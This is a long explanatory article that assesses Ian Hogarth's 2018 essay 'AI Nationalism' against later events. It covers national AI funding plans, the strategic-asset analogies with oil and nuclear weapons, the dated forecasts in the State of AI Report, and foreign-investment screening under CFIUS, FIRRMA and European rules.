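# "AI nationalism": Ian Hogarth's 2018 forecast of state competition over AI, and how it has held up

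## The 2018 essay and the world it was written in

AI nationalism is a form of geopolitics in which states treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a national asset to build at home, protect from foreign buyers and keep from rivals. The British investor Ian Hogarth popularised the phrase. In *AI Nationalism*, an essay he posted on his website on 13 June 2018, he predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would unsettle economies and armies so badly that governments would have to act. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples or by trial and error, instead of following rules that people wrote for it. Hogarth expected governments to support their own AI companies, stop foreign firms from buying those companies and compete for researchers. He thought AI would become "the single most important area of government policy". He called nationalism a dangerous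 path and hoped that countries would eventually move beyond it and share AI as a public good.

### Hogarth in 2018

Hogarth came to the subject from business. He studied engineering at Cambridge, specialised in machine learning and, for his master's project, built a program that classified images of breast cancer biopsies, according to *State of AI* (2018), a survey of the field he wrote with fellow investor Nathan Benaich. He then went to Beijing to learn Mandarin (Thornhill, 2019, *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth*). In 2007 he and two friends founded Songkick, a service that alerts music fans to concerts. He stepped down as its chief executive in early 2016, according to a newsletter from the music distributor The Orchard. By the time of the essay he had invested his own money in more than 30 start-ups, with a focus on machine learning. He took up his post in the British government five years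 later.

That record gave him a financial interest in the question, since he was urging the state to fund and protect the kind of company he invested in. His investments were modest, at £5,000 to £10,000 each by Thornhill's account. Protection could also have cost him money, because a government that blocks takeovers drives away the buyers early investors hope to sell to.

Hogarth had presented the argument in talks to researchers, investors, politicians and officials for nine months before he published it. He credited early feedback to a 2017 conference on machine learning at Ditchley, a country house in Oxfordshire that hosts policy discussions. He therefore had some version of the argument by about September 2017, when China had a national plan for AI but France, Britain and the European Union did not yet. His survey with Benaich appeared on 29 June 2018, sixteen days after the essay.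 It was the first edition of what became the yearly State of AI Report, and one part covered politics, including the national plans that governments had begun to publish.

### A race that had already begun

Two programs from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, did much to shape attitudes to AI at the time. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of Go, a board game that researchers had spent decades trying to get computers to master. Hogarth wrote that sixty million people watched live, and he called the match a "Sputnik Moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The South Korean government responded within two days by promising a trillion won ($863 million) for AI research over five years, according to Synced's *South Korea Aims High on AI, Pumps $2 Billion Into R&D* (2018). When AlphaGo played the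 world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in 2017, viewers in China could not watch live video of the games.

AlphaGo had learned from 30 million moves by human experts. AlphaZero, which followed about eighteen months after the match with Lee, learned only by playing against itself, and it beat AlphaGo as well as the best chess and shogi programs. Hogarth reported that leading researchers found it "uncanny" that a simpler method, with no human games to learn from, was both stronger and more general. He added that a huge gulf still separated AlphaZero from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

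China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Under the plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and tied it to national security. So the rivalry that Hogarth forecast was already official Chinese policy eleven months before he published his essay.

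Other governments followed in the spring of 2018, and Hogarth listed their plans with the cost of each. The costs are harder to compare than they appear in his list.

Hogarth's figure for France, €1.5 billion over four years, differs slightly from that of the French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation, which describes the same sum as public money for a five-year presidential term. Hogarth wrote that the UK government planned to invest £600 million, but the government's *AI Sector Deal* reaches that total, £603 million at most, by combining new money from the state, industry and universities. Up to £342 million more was to come from existing budgets. In the UK government's announcement of 26 April, *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), ministers put their own new funding at a little over £300 million, about half of what the essay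 implies.

The gap is widest for the European Union. Hogarth wrote that the European Commission wanted to invest €20 billion in AI by 2020. In the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), that number is a target for all public and private investment in the EU, up from an estimated €4–5 billion in 2017. The Commission's own contribution was about €1.5 billion over three years. Hogarth also described an expanded South Korean plan of $2.2 billion in May 2018, with six new research institutes and a goal of reaching the world's top four by 2022. Synced gives the amount as 2.2 trillion won, or about $2 billion, so Hogarth's 2.2 seems to come from the figure in won.

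None of this weakens Hogarth's argument much. He complained that states spent far too little on AI compared with the large technology companies, which he said had spent $20–30 billion in 2016, citing an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey. The corrected sums widen that gap. But the plans can't count as successes for the forecast, because they preceded it.

Hogarth was not alone in seeing a contest between states. In a report on AI published six days after his essay, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared data with coal and oil and suggested that AI could change the balance of power (CNAS, 2018). It cited China's 2030 goal and Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world".

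### Companies, chips and the powers of governments

A domestic champion is a company that leads its industry worldwide and is based in the country that supports it. Hogarth counted seven in AI, four of them American (Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu). No other country had one. DeepMind would have been Britain's best candidate, but it belonged to Google.

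A government that wants to keep such companies, or keep their products from a rival, has two main legal powers. Investment screening lets it review foreign purchases of domestic companies, or of stakes in them, and attach conditions to a deal, block it or reverse it. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews these deals for risks to national security. Export controls forbid companies to send certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users without a licence. For example, a government could use screening to stop a foreign rival from buying an AI chipmaker, and export controls to stop that rival from buying the chips.

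Chips matter because they supply compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a model until its answers improve. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first used for video games, suit this work because they can do many small calculations at once. Benaich and Hogarth gave an example in which 32 GPUs trained a model 25 times faster than one, with no loss of accuracy. They also showed how fast the use of compute had grown. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned Go by self-play alone, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012.

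The most advanced chips come from few places because few companies can make them. A new factory costs many billions of dollars, and its engineers need years of practice before enough chips on each silicon wafer work for the business to be profitable. In 2018, and for years afterwards, only the Dutch company ASML sold the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan was the main place for making other firms' designs. South Korea is also among "the handful of countries" that produce the high-end devices AI needs, according to *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

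China was not in that group, and its government's 2017 plan listed high-end chips among the things the country lacked. Hogarth called the chip industry arguably the weakest link in China's strategy, noting that the country spent $260 billion a year on importing semiconductor products, more than it spent on oil. Beijing had set up an investment fund for the industry in 2014, known as the "Big Fund". The essay gives conflicting figures for its size, 138 billion yuan ($21.9 billion) in one place and about $140 billion, from Credit Suisse, in another.

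### From forecast to label

Hogarth foresaw what he called a "techno-nationalist agenda", but techno-nationalism is much older than his essay. Techno-nationalists hold that a nation's security and standing depend on its control of key technologies. American officials reasoned this way in the 1980s, when they pressed Japan over its exports of memory chips. AI nationalism narrows the idea to one technology, which Hogarth thought would affect nearly every area of policy. He called it "omni-use", a word he borrowed from Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI. He also turned the doctrine into a prediction that improvements in machine learning would draw states in, much as oil and nuclear technology had, and that their money would then make it improve faster.

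Hogarth chose the word "nationalism" with some care. The essay quotes George Orwell, who in 1945 distinguished patriotism, a defensive devotion to a place and a way of life, from nationalism, which he thought inseparable from the desire for power. Hogarth recommended a kind of "AI Patriotism" to smaller countries for the short term, but that phrase, unlike "AI nationalism", never caught on.

The first readers were friendly. One of them was Matt Clifford, whom Hogarth had thanked in the essay for his comments. In the week it came out, Clifford called it a "must read" in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, his weekly newsletter on technology and politics. Besides redistribution, he was most interested in the prospect of "AI client states", countries with no strategic AI capability of their own that would have to align themselves with a superpower that had it. He mildly disagreed only about British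 politics. Hogarth thought that the Labour party under Jeremy Corbyn cared about nationalising railways and gave no thought to DeepMind. Clifford was less sure, because he had heard from people close to the leadership that they were open to radical ideas on technology.

Within two weeks the phrase had begun to change its meaning. The Next Web's *Expert predicts ‘AI nationalism’ will change geopolitical landscape* (2018), published on 26 June, treated AI nationalism as a present fact, saying that the United States and China "have become AI nationalists". The Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, which drew on the national strategies that were public by the end of August 2018, said that the term had become popular immediately after Hogarth's essay, and that China, the United States, India, Britain and France had announced their intention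 to pursue some form of it. Its evidence is a list of strategies and military programmes, so the label seems to be the article's own and not one that the five governments had adopted. The article also uses "AI nationalization" to mean that states and companies pool their resources and align their aims, whereas Hogarth meant ownership when he wrote that governments might nationalise AI companies.

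*The birth of AI nationalism* (Spence, 2019) brought the phrase to readers of the *New Statesman*, a British political weekly, the following April. Sebastian Spence, a strategy consultant, judged that Hogarth's prediction "does not appear to be an exaggeration". He offered thin support, citing rising investment, American and Chinese wariness of foreign interference, and Putin's remark, which predated the essay and so could hardly confirm it. Hogarth was still known for the phrase in January 2021, when Clifford interviewed him for a podcast, Thoughts in Between's *Ian Hogarth* (2021). The programme notes introduced him as "well known as the author of 'AI nationalism'".

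Researchers who later took up the term disagreed about how much it covers. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays from a research group in New York, applies it to almost any industrial policy for AI, from direct investment and tax credits to competition law. Aaronson (2024), in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, examines much the same policies from the perspective of international trade but defines the term more narrowly. Susan Aaronson reserves it for policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, whether or not anyone intended that effect, so a government that merely builds up AI at home does not qualify. *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future*, an opinion piece in E-International Relations, broadens the term to include writing national values into code. By 2026 the term had spread widely enough that a fashion magazine, nss magazine,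 published an explainer titled *What is "AI nationalism"?*.

Which policies count as AI nationalism depends on the definition. The AI Now Institute's includes France's €1.5 billion. Aaronson's appears to exclude it, but a ban on selling chips to a rival fits her definition exactly. Hogarth's definition covers both. His list of what states can do ranges from research grants to nationalisation, and he expected the growth to be in the more forceful measures.

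A newer phrase, "sovereign AI", is often used alongside "AI nationalism". It means AI that a state can build, run or govern without depending on a foreign company or government, though people differ widely on how much independence they have in mind. Aaronson describes the strong version as AI that a nation develops for its people, by its people and within its borders. Sovereign AI is something a country might have, while AI nationalism is a way for a government to behave. A government can seek sovereign AI without obstructing anyone, and it can practise AI nationalism with no hope of self-sufficiency, for instance by vetoing the sale of a start-up that runs its models on imported chips.

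Often, though, both terms fit the same policy. By January 2026 the UK government had a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back British AI companies, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report. Hogarth's list includes direct investment in key companies, so the unit is an instrument of AI nationalism in his sense. In Aaronson's sense, it would become one only if the money made it harder for foreign companies to compete.

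## The argument step by step, and the claims that can be checked

Hogarth predicted that continued improvements in machine learning would unsettle economies, armies and science. Governments would respond to protect themselves, their responses would turn into a race, and the race would make machine learning improve faster. Governments could do everything he predicted for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute, so it matters whether each causal step holds, as well as whether the outcomes occurred.

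### From better machines to rival states

For the first link in his argument, Hogarth listed recent results, including programs that classified skin cancers about as accurately as people and a Microsoft system that translated Chinese news into English as well as non-expert translators did. He assumed that progress would continue at about that pace and did not argue that it had to.

Hogarth traces the instability to three sources. First, AI creates huge new businesses and destroys millions of jobs. In the extreme case, the country that invests most effectively ends up with the strongest economy. Second, AI changes war through cyberattack, cyberdefence and partly autonomous weapons. In the extreme case, the country that invests earliest and most aggressively gains military supremacy. Third, a more general AI would speed up scientific research, which Hogarth thought might be the most profound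 source of instability. The leading country might, for instance, build the first viable fusion reactor and pull away from everyone else in technology as a whole.

Countries would not feel these pressures equally. Carmaking was over 10% of Germany's economy and 4% of Britain's, so self-driving cars mattered more to Germany. Machines also replace people sooner where labour is expensive. Avidbots, a Canadian maker of cleaning robots in which Hogarth had invested, was growing fastest in Australia because cleaners cost more there. A country without a leading AI company of its own can't easily tax the winners to compensate the losers. Hogarth quoted the Beijing investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected most such countries to become economically dependent on America or China.

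The step from instability to nationalism is the weakest in the argument. A government that faces mass unemployment or new weapons could redistribute income, regulate at home or negotiate a treaty, none of which requires blocking a takeover. Hogarth expected rivalry because economic, military and technological supremacy have always been powerful motives for states. He acknowledged evidence of growing ties, citing Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI policy: between 2016 and 2017, Chinese-backed deals in American start-ups rose from 19 to 31, and American-backed deals in Chinese start-ups from 5 to 20. He judged that the shock from AI would be large enough to override such ties. He may well be right, but this is a judgement about politics that does not follow from the technology itself.

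He also argued that a government that wanted to compete in AI would first have to gain some control over technology it didn't own. The seven big technology companies knew more about machine learning than any state, and they didn't always do what their governments wanted. Google, for example, had just decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 of its employees protested.

Hogarth used "arms race" mostly as a figure of speech for a competition in which the value of what each side builds depends partly on being ahead of the other. He meant a smaller part of it literally, referring to autonomous weapons and cyberattack. Three years later, *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) called AI "literally an arms race", on the grounds that armies had now deployed autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

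In the last step of the argument, state competition feeds back into AI progress. Hogarth thought that if states mobilised, investment in AI could reach 10 to 100 times its 2018 level, and AGI might arrive sooner. He conceded that more money does not always buy more progress, but he did not consider that several of the measures he predicted would work against it. Researchers who can't read each other's results, start-ups that lose their foreign investors and companies barred from working with foreign partners will all tend to move more slowly. Whether a race speeds up AI depends on whether the extra money outweighs these barriers.

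### Oil, the bomb and electricity

Hogarth's precedents for state involvement were oil and nuclear technology. Both have civilian and military uses, and governments soon became primary actors in both and stayed that way. He pointed to America's 6,800 nuclear warheads and the 695 million barrels in its strategic oil reserve. He also used the bomb as an example of how fast a state can move once it decides to. American officials at first ignored the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to interest them in nuclear weapons. Then the Manhattan Project grew from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years, at a cost of $25 billion in 2016 money.

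Ding, who had commented on the essay before Hogarth published it, later gave the comparison with oil a more rigorous treatment. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, asked what makes a good or technology "strategic", in the sense that it needs attention from the top of government. Their answer is a product of three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

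Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or cost to the country that does not fall on the company or military service making the decision, which will therefore make the wrong choice for the nation if left alone. "Nationalization" here means how far the externality favours one nation over its rivals, not state ownership. The factors are multiplied, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily buy or make them, so they need no special attention. Basic science has large spillovers, but rivals benefit too because they can read the published papers. By this reasoning, AI research was less strategic when laboratories published it openly, and it becomes more strategic each time they decide to withhold results.

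Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which such externalities arise. Some industries, like aircraft engines, take so much money and time to master that newcomers rarely catch up. Other assets, like railways in the nineteenth century, raise productivity far beyond the companies that own them. And some goods come from so few suppliers that an enemy can cut them off, as Britain did in the First World War when its blockade stopped Germany from importing the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives. Oil and chips are strategic in all three ways. AI is too, to some degree, but Ding and Dafoe think the productivity gains to other companies matter most, because AI is a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries.

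So the oil parallel fits chips better than it fits the models that run on them. It also suggests using embargoes as a weapon, which plays no part in Hogarth's argument. In 1941 the United States, which supplied 80% of Japan's oil, stopped selling oil to Japan, with devastating effects on the Japanese military. One lesson Hogarth did draw from the history of oil was that the US government had alternated between promoting its oil giants abroad and attacking them as monopolies at home. He expected it to favor promotion with Google and Amazon.

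The nuclear parallel is weaker. The American government ran the project that built the bomb, whereas companies were building AI and, by Hogarth's own account, were ahead of every government. Ding and Dafoe also point out that a state may have to keep buying oil or chips from abroad, but not nuclear weapons. They quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who thinks AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. If Horowitz is right, much of the advantage will go to countries whose factories, hospitals and armies learn to use AI well, whoever builds the best model. Armies have a poor record at this. In the 1980s American weapon systems used some 400 programming languages and variants, and the Air Force sent nobody when the Pentagon called its contractors together to agree on a standard.

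Ding and Dafoe expected the effective spread of AI to take decades if it followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. American businesses have at least begun quickly, with the share paying for AI tools rising from 5% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, according to Benaich's *State of AI Report*. These figures don't settle how fast AI will spread effectively, because buying a subscription is much easier than reorganising a company around it.

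The choice of analogy affects which policies make sense. If AI is like electricity, there is a good case for public funding. Ding and Dafoe cite a study of six general-purpose technologies that found large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up their commercial development. There is a stronger case for blocking sales and seizing companies if AI is like oil or a weapon. A government that misjudges this can hurt itself. In 1986 the United States treated its entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that had been reducing its dependence on Japan.

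### Nine things a state can do

Hogarth listed nine basic actions open to a state that wants to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had taken them over the previous decade:

1. Fund research or academic institutions that focus on machine learning.
2. Help set standards and regulations that suit the state's own concerns and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital, and so invest in the sector indirectly.
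4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a key customer of domestic champions, as national and local government in China had for SenseTime, a facial recognition company.
6. Block foreign companies from acquiring domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investors from putting money into domestic AI companies.
8. Block partnerships between domestic AI companies and foreign ones.
9. Nationalise key domestic AI companies.

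He expected "a lot more activity at the bottom of the list" within a few years. Above all, he thought political leaders would start to question whether foreigners should be able to buy important AI start-ups, and might want to undo completed sales. His main example was Google's purchase of DeepMind.

Hogarth's list does not include export controls, though he came close. He identified semiconductors as China's weak point, and he reported that in April 2018 Washington was considering emergency economic powers that would let it block partnerships between American and Chinese companies. Blocking partnerships could prevent some technology transfers, but he did not predict that a state would forbid its chipmakers to sell to a rival, a different and much blunter measure. The list also omits limits on what a country's own investors may fund abroad, since its seventh action covers only incoming investment.

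The omission suggests that Hogarth had in mind a contest in which states protect the companies they already have, since that is mainly what the restrictions he listed do. An export control instead reduces the sales of a state's own companies in order to hold back foreign ones. Ding and Dafoe examined this problem for chipmaking machines, where American firms had about half the world market. Refusing to supply China would exploit its dependence, but European and Japanese competitors could gain the lost sales and grow stronger over time.

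### Twelve claims

The essay makes many more predictions than those in the list of actions. Twelve are definite enough to check, though several come with conditions that are easy to overlook. Some describe things that had already begun when Hogarth published.

| No. | Claim | Conditions Hogarth attached | Position in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI becomes the single most important area of government policy | Other crises, such as Brexit or climate change, can take up leaders' attention | China had a national plan and a 2030 goal |
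| 2 | Governments block foreign takeovers of AI companies and foreign investment in them, and perhaps reverse past takeovers | More of this "over the next few years"; leaders at least begin to question such deals | Washington had blocked several chip deals; France had announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need approval |
| 3 | Governments block partnerships between domestic and foreign AI companies | More of this over the next few years | Washington was considering it |
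| 4 | Governments nationalise key AI companies | More of this over the next few years | There was talk of the Chinese state taking 1% stakes in technology companies |
| 5 | The United States brings no antitrust action against Google or Amazon | Holds "for now", because Washington cares more about competing with China | Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing made a similar case for Facebook |
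| 6 | Smaller states can afford to compete with the United States and China | True "in theory", with the leading companies' compute costs in the hundreds of millions | Britain and Canada had unusually strong researchers |
| 7 | Governments spend far more, and investment in AI could reach 10 to 100 times its 2018 level | The multiple applies only if states mobilise as they did for the bomb | States spent far less than the large technology companies |
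| 8 | States compete for AI researchers | Scarce experts may matter less if large numbers of competent engineers are enough | China was offering incentives to foreign researchers |
| 9 | Leading researchers stop publishing some of their work | They do so to keep it from malicious actors | OpenAI had announced that it expected to publish less |
| 10 | Taiwan and the Korean peninsula become more fraught for American and Chinese foreign policy | Follows from China's weakness in chips | The United States and China were already at odds over chips |
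| 11 | The race speeds up AI and shortens the time to AGI | More money does not always produce more progress | Developers were rapidly increasing their use of compute |
| 12 | A period of AI nationalism gives way to cooperation, with AI as a global public good | Needs investment in international organisations during the nationalist period | OpenAI, then a non-profit, was his nearest example |

The figure in claim 7 is ambiguous because Hogarth applied the multiple to "investment in AI research and commercialisation" without specifying whose. Since he was discussing what states might do, a reader could take it to mean public money, but the phrase also covers companies' spending. Public budgets and total investment therefore need separate checks.

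Hogarth attached no probabilities to his twelve claims and no dates beyond "the next few years", which makes it easy to grade them too generously. Almost any story about AI and governments since 2018 resembles one of them, so a fair grade requires more than evidence that something similar happened.

The first test is **direction**, or whether governments did more of what Hogarth predicted after June 2018 than they had done before. Another blocked chip deal is weak evidence by itself, because the United States and Germany had already stopped a Chinese fund from buying Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, in 2016. A clear rise in the number of blocked deals, or a new law that makes blocking them routine, is much better evidence.

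The **actor** has to match the claim too. Most of the claims are about states, so a company that makes the same choice for commercial reasons does not confirm them. Claim 9 is an exception, because Hogarth expected laboratories and companies as well as countries to hold back research.

**Cause** is the hardest to establish and the most revealing. Hogarth argues that governments act because AI threatens their wealth, security or standing relative to other states. If a regulator blocks a merger because it would raise prices, his prediction comes true, but not for the reason he gave. Claim 5 is unusually useful for checking cause because Hogarth stated his reason along with the prediction.

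Read generously, "the next few years" runs to about the middle of 2023, and claims 2 to 4 can be judged early or late by that date. The other claims can only be checked against what had happened by December 2026.

A claim was right if it passes on all four counts. It was partly right if governments moved in the predicted direction but for another reason, through another actor, or well after the few years Hogarth allowed. Claims 11 and 12 may have to stay open, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without a race, and the claim about cooperation has no deadline.

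### The forecasts with deadlines

Hogarth did put his name to a stricter test. Benaich and Hogarth ended the first State of AI Report with eight forecasts for the next twelve months. Four of them bear on AI nationalism:

- American and Chinese technology companies would buy European machine learning companies for more than $5 billion in total.
- The government of a country in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, would block an American or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine learning company worth over $100 million.
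- Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China.
- A major research institution would "go dark", withholding important work because of geopolitical concerns.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, a scorecard of every forecast in the series, counts the first three as failures and the last as a hit. The hit was based on decisions by OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, to hold back research, though it is questionable whether geopolitics had much to do with either decision.

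In July 2018, within weeks of publication, China stopped the American company Qualcomm from buying the Dutch chipmaker NXP for $44 billion. This came close to meeting the forecast's conditions: a government had blocked an American technology company's very large foreign acquisition, in an industry on which AI depends. But it didn't count, because China is not in the OECD and NXP was not a machine learning company.

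The essay predicted that political leaders would "start to question" takeovers. The report made a more precise prediction, that a particular kind of government would block a particular kind of deal within a year, and this did not happen. The essay's looser prediction soon looked right. In the State of AI Report (2020), Hogarth and Benaich recalled it and wrote that new legislation in several countries suggested it was coming true.

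Hogarth and Benaich co-wrote five editions, the last of which was the *State of AI Report 2022*. Benaich has been the sole author since the *State of AI Report 2023*, published the year Hogarth took up his government post. Later forecasts are therefore not evidence of Hogarth's judgement, although a few are relevant to his thesis.

Three more predictions from the joint editions concern the politics of AI. In 2020 the pair wrongly predicted that Chinese and European defence start-ups would together raise over $100 million in response to American military spending on AI. The same year, they correctly predicted that the American chip company Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the British chip designer Arm. In 2022 they expected an elected British, American or European politician to back a proposal to regulate AGI laboratories like biosafety laboratories, but none did within the year.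 Including the four from 2018, two of the seven predictions were correct.

Benaich's later forecasts had mixed results. He correctly predicted in 2023 that global governance of AI would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. In 2024 he predicted that a foreign state would invest at least $10 billion in a large American AI laboratory, triggering a national security review. He graded that forecast as partly correct, which seems generous because the Gulf states' big deals were for infrastructure, not stakes in laboratories. He was wrong in 2025 to predict that "AI neutrality" would become a foreign policy doctrine among countries without sovereign AI.

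The full record, split by author, looks like this:

| Editions | Authors | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hit rate | With half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Benaich and Hogarth | 39 | 21 | 4 | 14 | 54% | 59% |
| 2023–2025 | Benaich | 30 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 40% | 55% |
| All | | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

A hit rate of around half is better than it sounds, because many of the forecasts name an unlikely event, such as the collapse of a particular merger, and random guesses would do far worse. But the authors choose the questions and grade their own forecasts, and the State of AI Report advises readers to be suspicious of forecasts graded as partly correct for that reason. The report also has a rule against editing a forecast after publication, but the scorecard shows at least one lapse. In 2023 Benaich predicted that a large AI company would acquire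 a maker of chips for running AI models. The next edition widened this to "acquires or builds" and graded it a hit.

In a July 2026 analysis of the forecasts from 2018 to 2024, geopolitics and investment were the weakest subjects. Each scored 38%, counting partial hits as half, well below industry at 75%. The geopolitics score rests on only four forecasts (one hit, one partial and two misses), so one different result would change it a great deal. The one hit was for a research breakthrough by a laboratory in China, which has little to do with what governments do. The score also leaves out the forecasts about chips in the trade war and about research going dark, which the scorecard lists under hardware and safety. Adding three geopolitical forecasts from 2025 raises the score to 43%, but the sample is still tiny.

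### Right too early

The failed forecasts were wrong about "timing, more than direction", according to the State of AI Report. The best example is the forecast about Asian chip companies, which failed when its deadline passed in June 2019. In May 2020, American sanctions forced Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the main manufacturer of advanced chips for other firms, to stop taking orders from the Chinese company Huawei. By 2022, chips were at the centre of American export controls.

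How much credit a forecast like that deserves depends partly on who was relying on it. A screening law takes years to prepare, so a minister who read the essay in 2018 and started drafting one would have lost nothing by being early. But an investor who used it to predict whether a government would allow a start-up's sale that winter would have got the wrong answer.

Another reason for caution is that a forecast with no deadline is more likely to have come true the later it is checked. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in any given year, independently of other years. A forecaster who predicts it within twelve months has a 10% chance of being right. One who sets no deadline, and whose readers check eight and a half years later, has about a 59% chance, because the chance that the event still hasn't happened is 0.9 to the power 8.5, or about 41%. Both forecasters know the same amount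 about the world, and the second is more likely to be right only because the event has had more time to happen.

Hogarth wrote in the essay that states have "tremendous inertia" but can build great momentum once they move, which would explain slow starts. This explanation fits the record of the dated forecasts quite well. It also makes the undated ones harder to disprove, since a supporter can blame any delay on inertia.

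The twelve claims are not equally informative when they come true. More state spending on AI was easy to predict in 2018, because so many governments were announcing plans, and only the size of the increase was in much doubt. Claim 5 was riskier because a single lawsuit could refute it, although the words "for now" leave some room for argument. Claim 6 was riskier still, because it depended on how much compute leading AI research would need, which Hogarth knew was rising rapidly, and on whether medium-sized countries would pay for it.

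## Blocking foreign takeovers and investments

Hogarth expected governments to stop foreigners from buying AI companies, and his evidence included three deals from the two years before he published. In 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, a German maker of industrial robots, for €4.5 billion, according to Hogarth. Germany's economics minister said he would welcome a rival European bid, but none came, and his ministry found no grounds to stop the sale.

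A Chinese fund's bid for Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, failed a few months later. Germany cleared the sale and then withdrew the clearance. Aixtron had a subsidiary in California, which allowed President Obama to intervene, and in December 2016 he prohibited the fund from buying the American business. His order covered only that business, but the fund dropped its whole bid.

In March 2018 President Trump blocked Broadcom's $117 billion bid for Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips. Broadcom was legally based in Singapore but was moving its legal base to the United States at the time. American officials expected Broadcom to cut Qualcomm's research budget, which would help the Chinese company Huawei get ahead in 5G mobile networks. This worried them more than the risk that Broadcom would pass secrets to a rival.

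None of the three targets was an AI company in the sense that DeepMind is, but the cases show how far screening could already reach in 2018. A government could stop a sale between two foreign companies if the target had a local subsidiary, and a buyer could not count on avoiding a block by changing its legal address. American blocks had also started to increase before the essay. Presidents prohibited only two foreign purchases before 2016, in 1990 and 2012, and then one a year from 2016 to 2018.

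### How an American review works

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, whose nine permanent voting members are seven government departments and two White House offices. Filing is voluntary for most deals. Companies can submit either a full notice or a declaration, a shorter form that the committee must answer within 30 days. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If officials need longer, they open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which they can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.

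CFIUS can clear a deal, with or without conditions, but it cannot ban one. It can instead refer the deal to the President, who then has 15 days to decide whether to ban it and must announce the decision. Companies that expect a ban usually withdraw first.

Companies have a good reason to file with CFIUS even when they don't have to. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, neither it nor the President will normally reopen the case unless the companies misled officials or broke the terms. Deals that were never filed lack this protection. In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based video app popular in the United States, without filing, and later merged it into TikTok. In 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

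CFIUS lists more than a dozen kinds of conditions in its annual report for 2025. The committee can forbid a company to share certain technical information with its new owner. It can also require the company to keep certain facilities in the United States, separate its computer networks, appoint a government-approved security officer or director, or promise to keep supplying the government. Terms like these could let an AI developer accept foreign money without giving the investor access to its model.

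Congress expanded CFIUS review in August 2018, two months after the essay, with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). Until then, CFIUS had dealt mainly with purchases that gave a foreign buyer control. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) explains that FIRRMA added some smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A foreign fund with 5% of a start-up can now fall under review if it gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. FIRRMA also made filing compulsory for certain deals, including some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest.

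FIRRMA extended CFIUS's powers well beyond takeovers, the sixth action on Hogarth's list, to ordinary venture capital investments, the seventh. He deserves limited credit for foreseeing this, because the bill had been before Congress since November 2017.

The law treats only some AI companies as sensitive. It defines "critical technologies" mostly as items that already need an export licence, so two AI start-ups of the same size can have different duties. In September 2022, however, President Biden told CFIUS to consider American leadership in AI, among other technologies, when it reviews any deal.

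### French, European and Chinese rules

France acted quickly on the January 2018 plan that Hogarth had noted. A decree that November added AI research and development for sensitive uses, such as defence, to the activities for which foreign buyers need approval. France put AI on a list of critical technologies in 2020, and in 2024 it permanently lowered the threshold for needing approval to invest in publicly traded companies.

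The European Union cannot block a deal itself; the country where the target is based decides. The EU's 2019 regulation, which took full effect in October 2020, made governments tell each other and the European Commission about deals they were screening, and allowed the Commission to give an opinion. It named AI among the technologies governments could consider, but did not require them to have a screening law. A revision that EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 requires every member state to have one and to screen certain sectors, including AI, but leaves the final decision with national governments.

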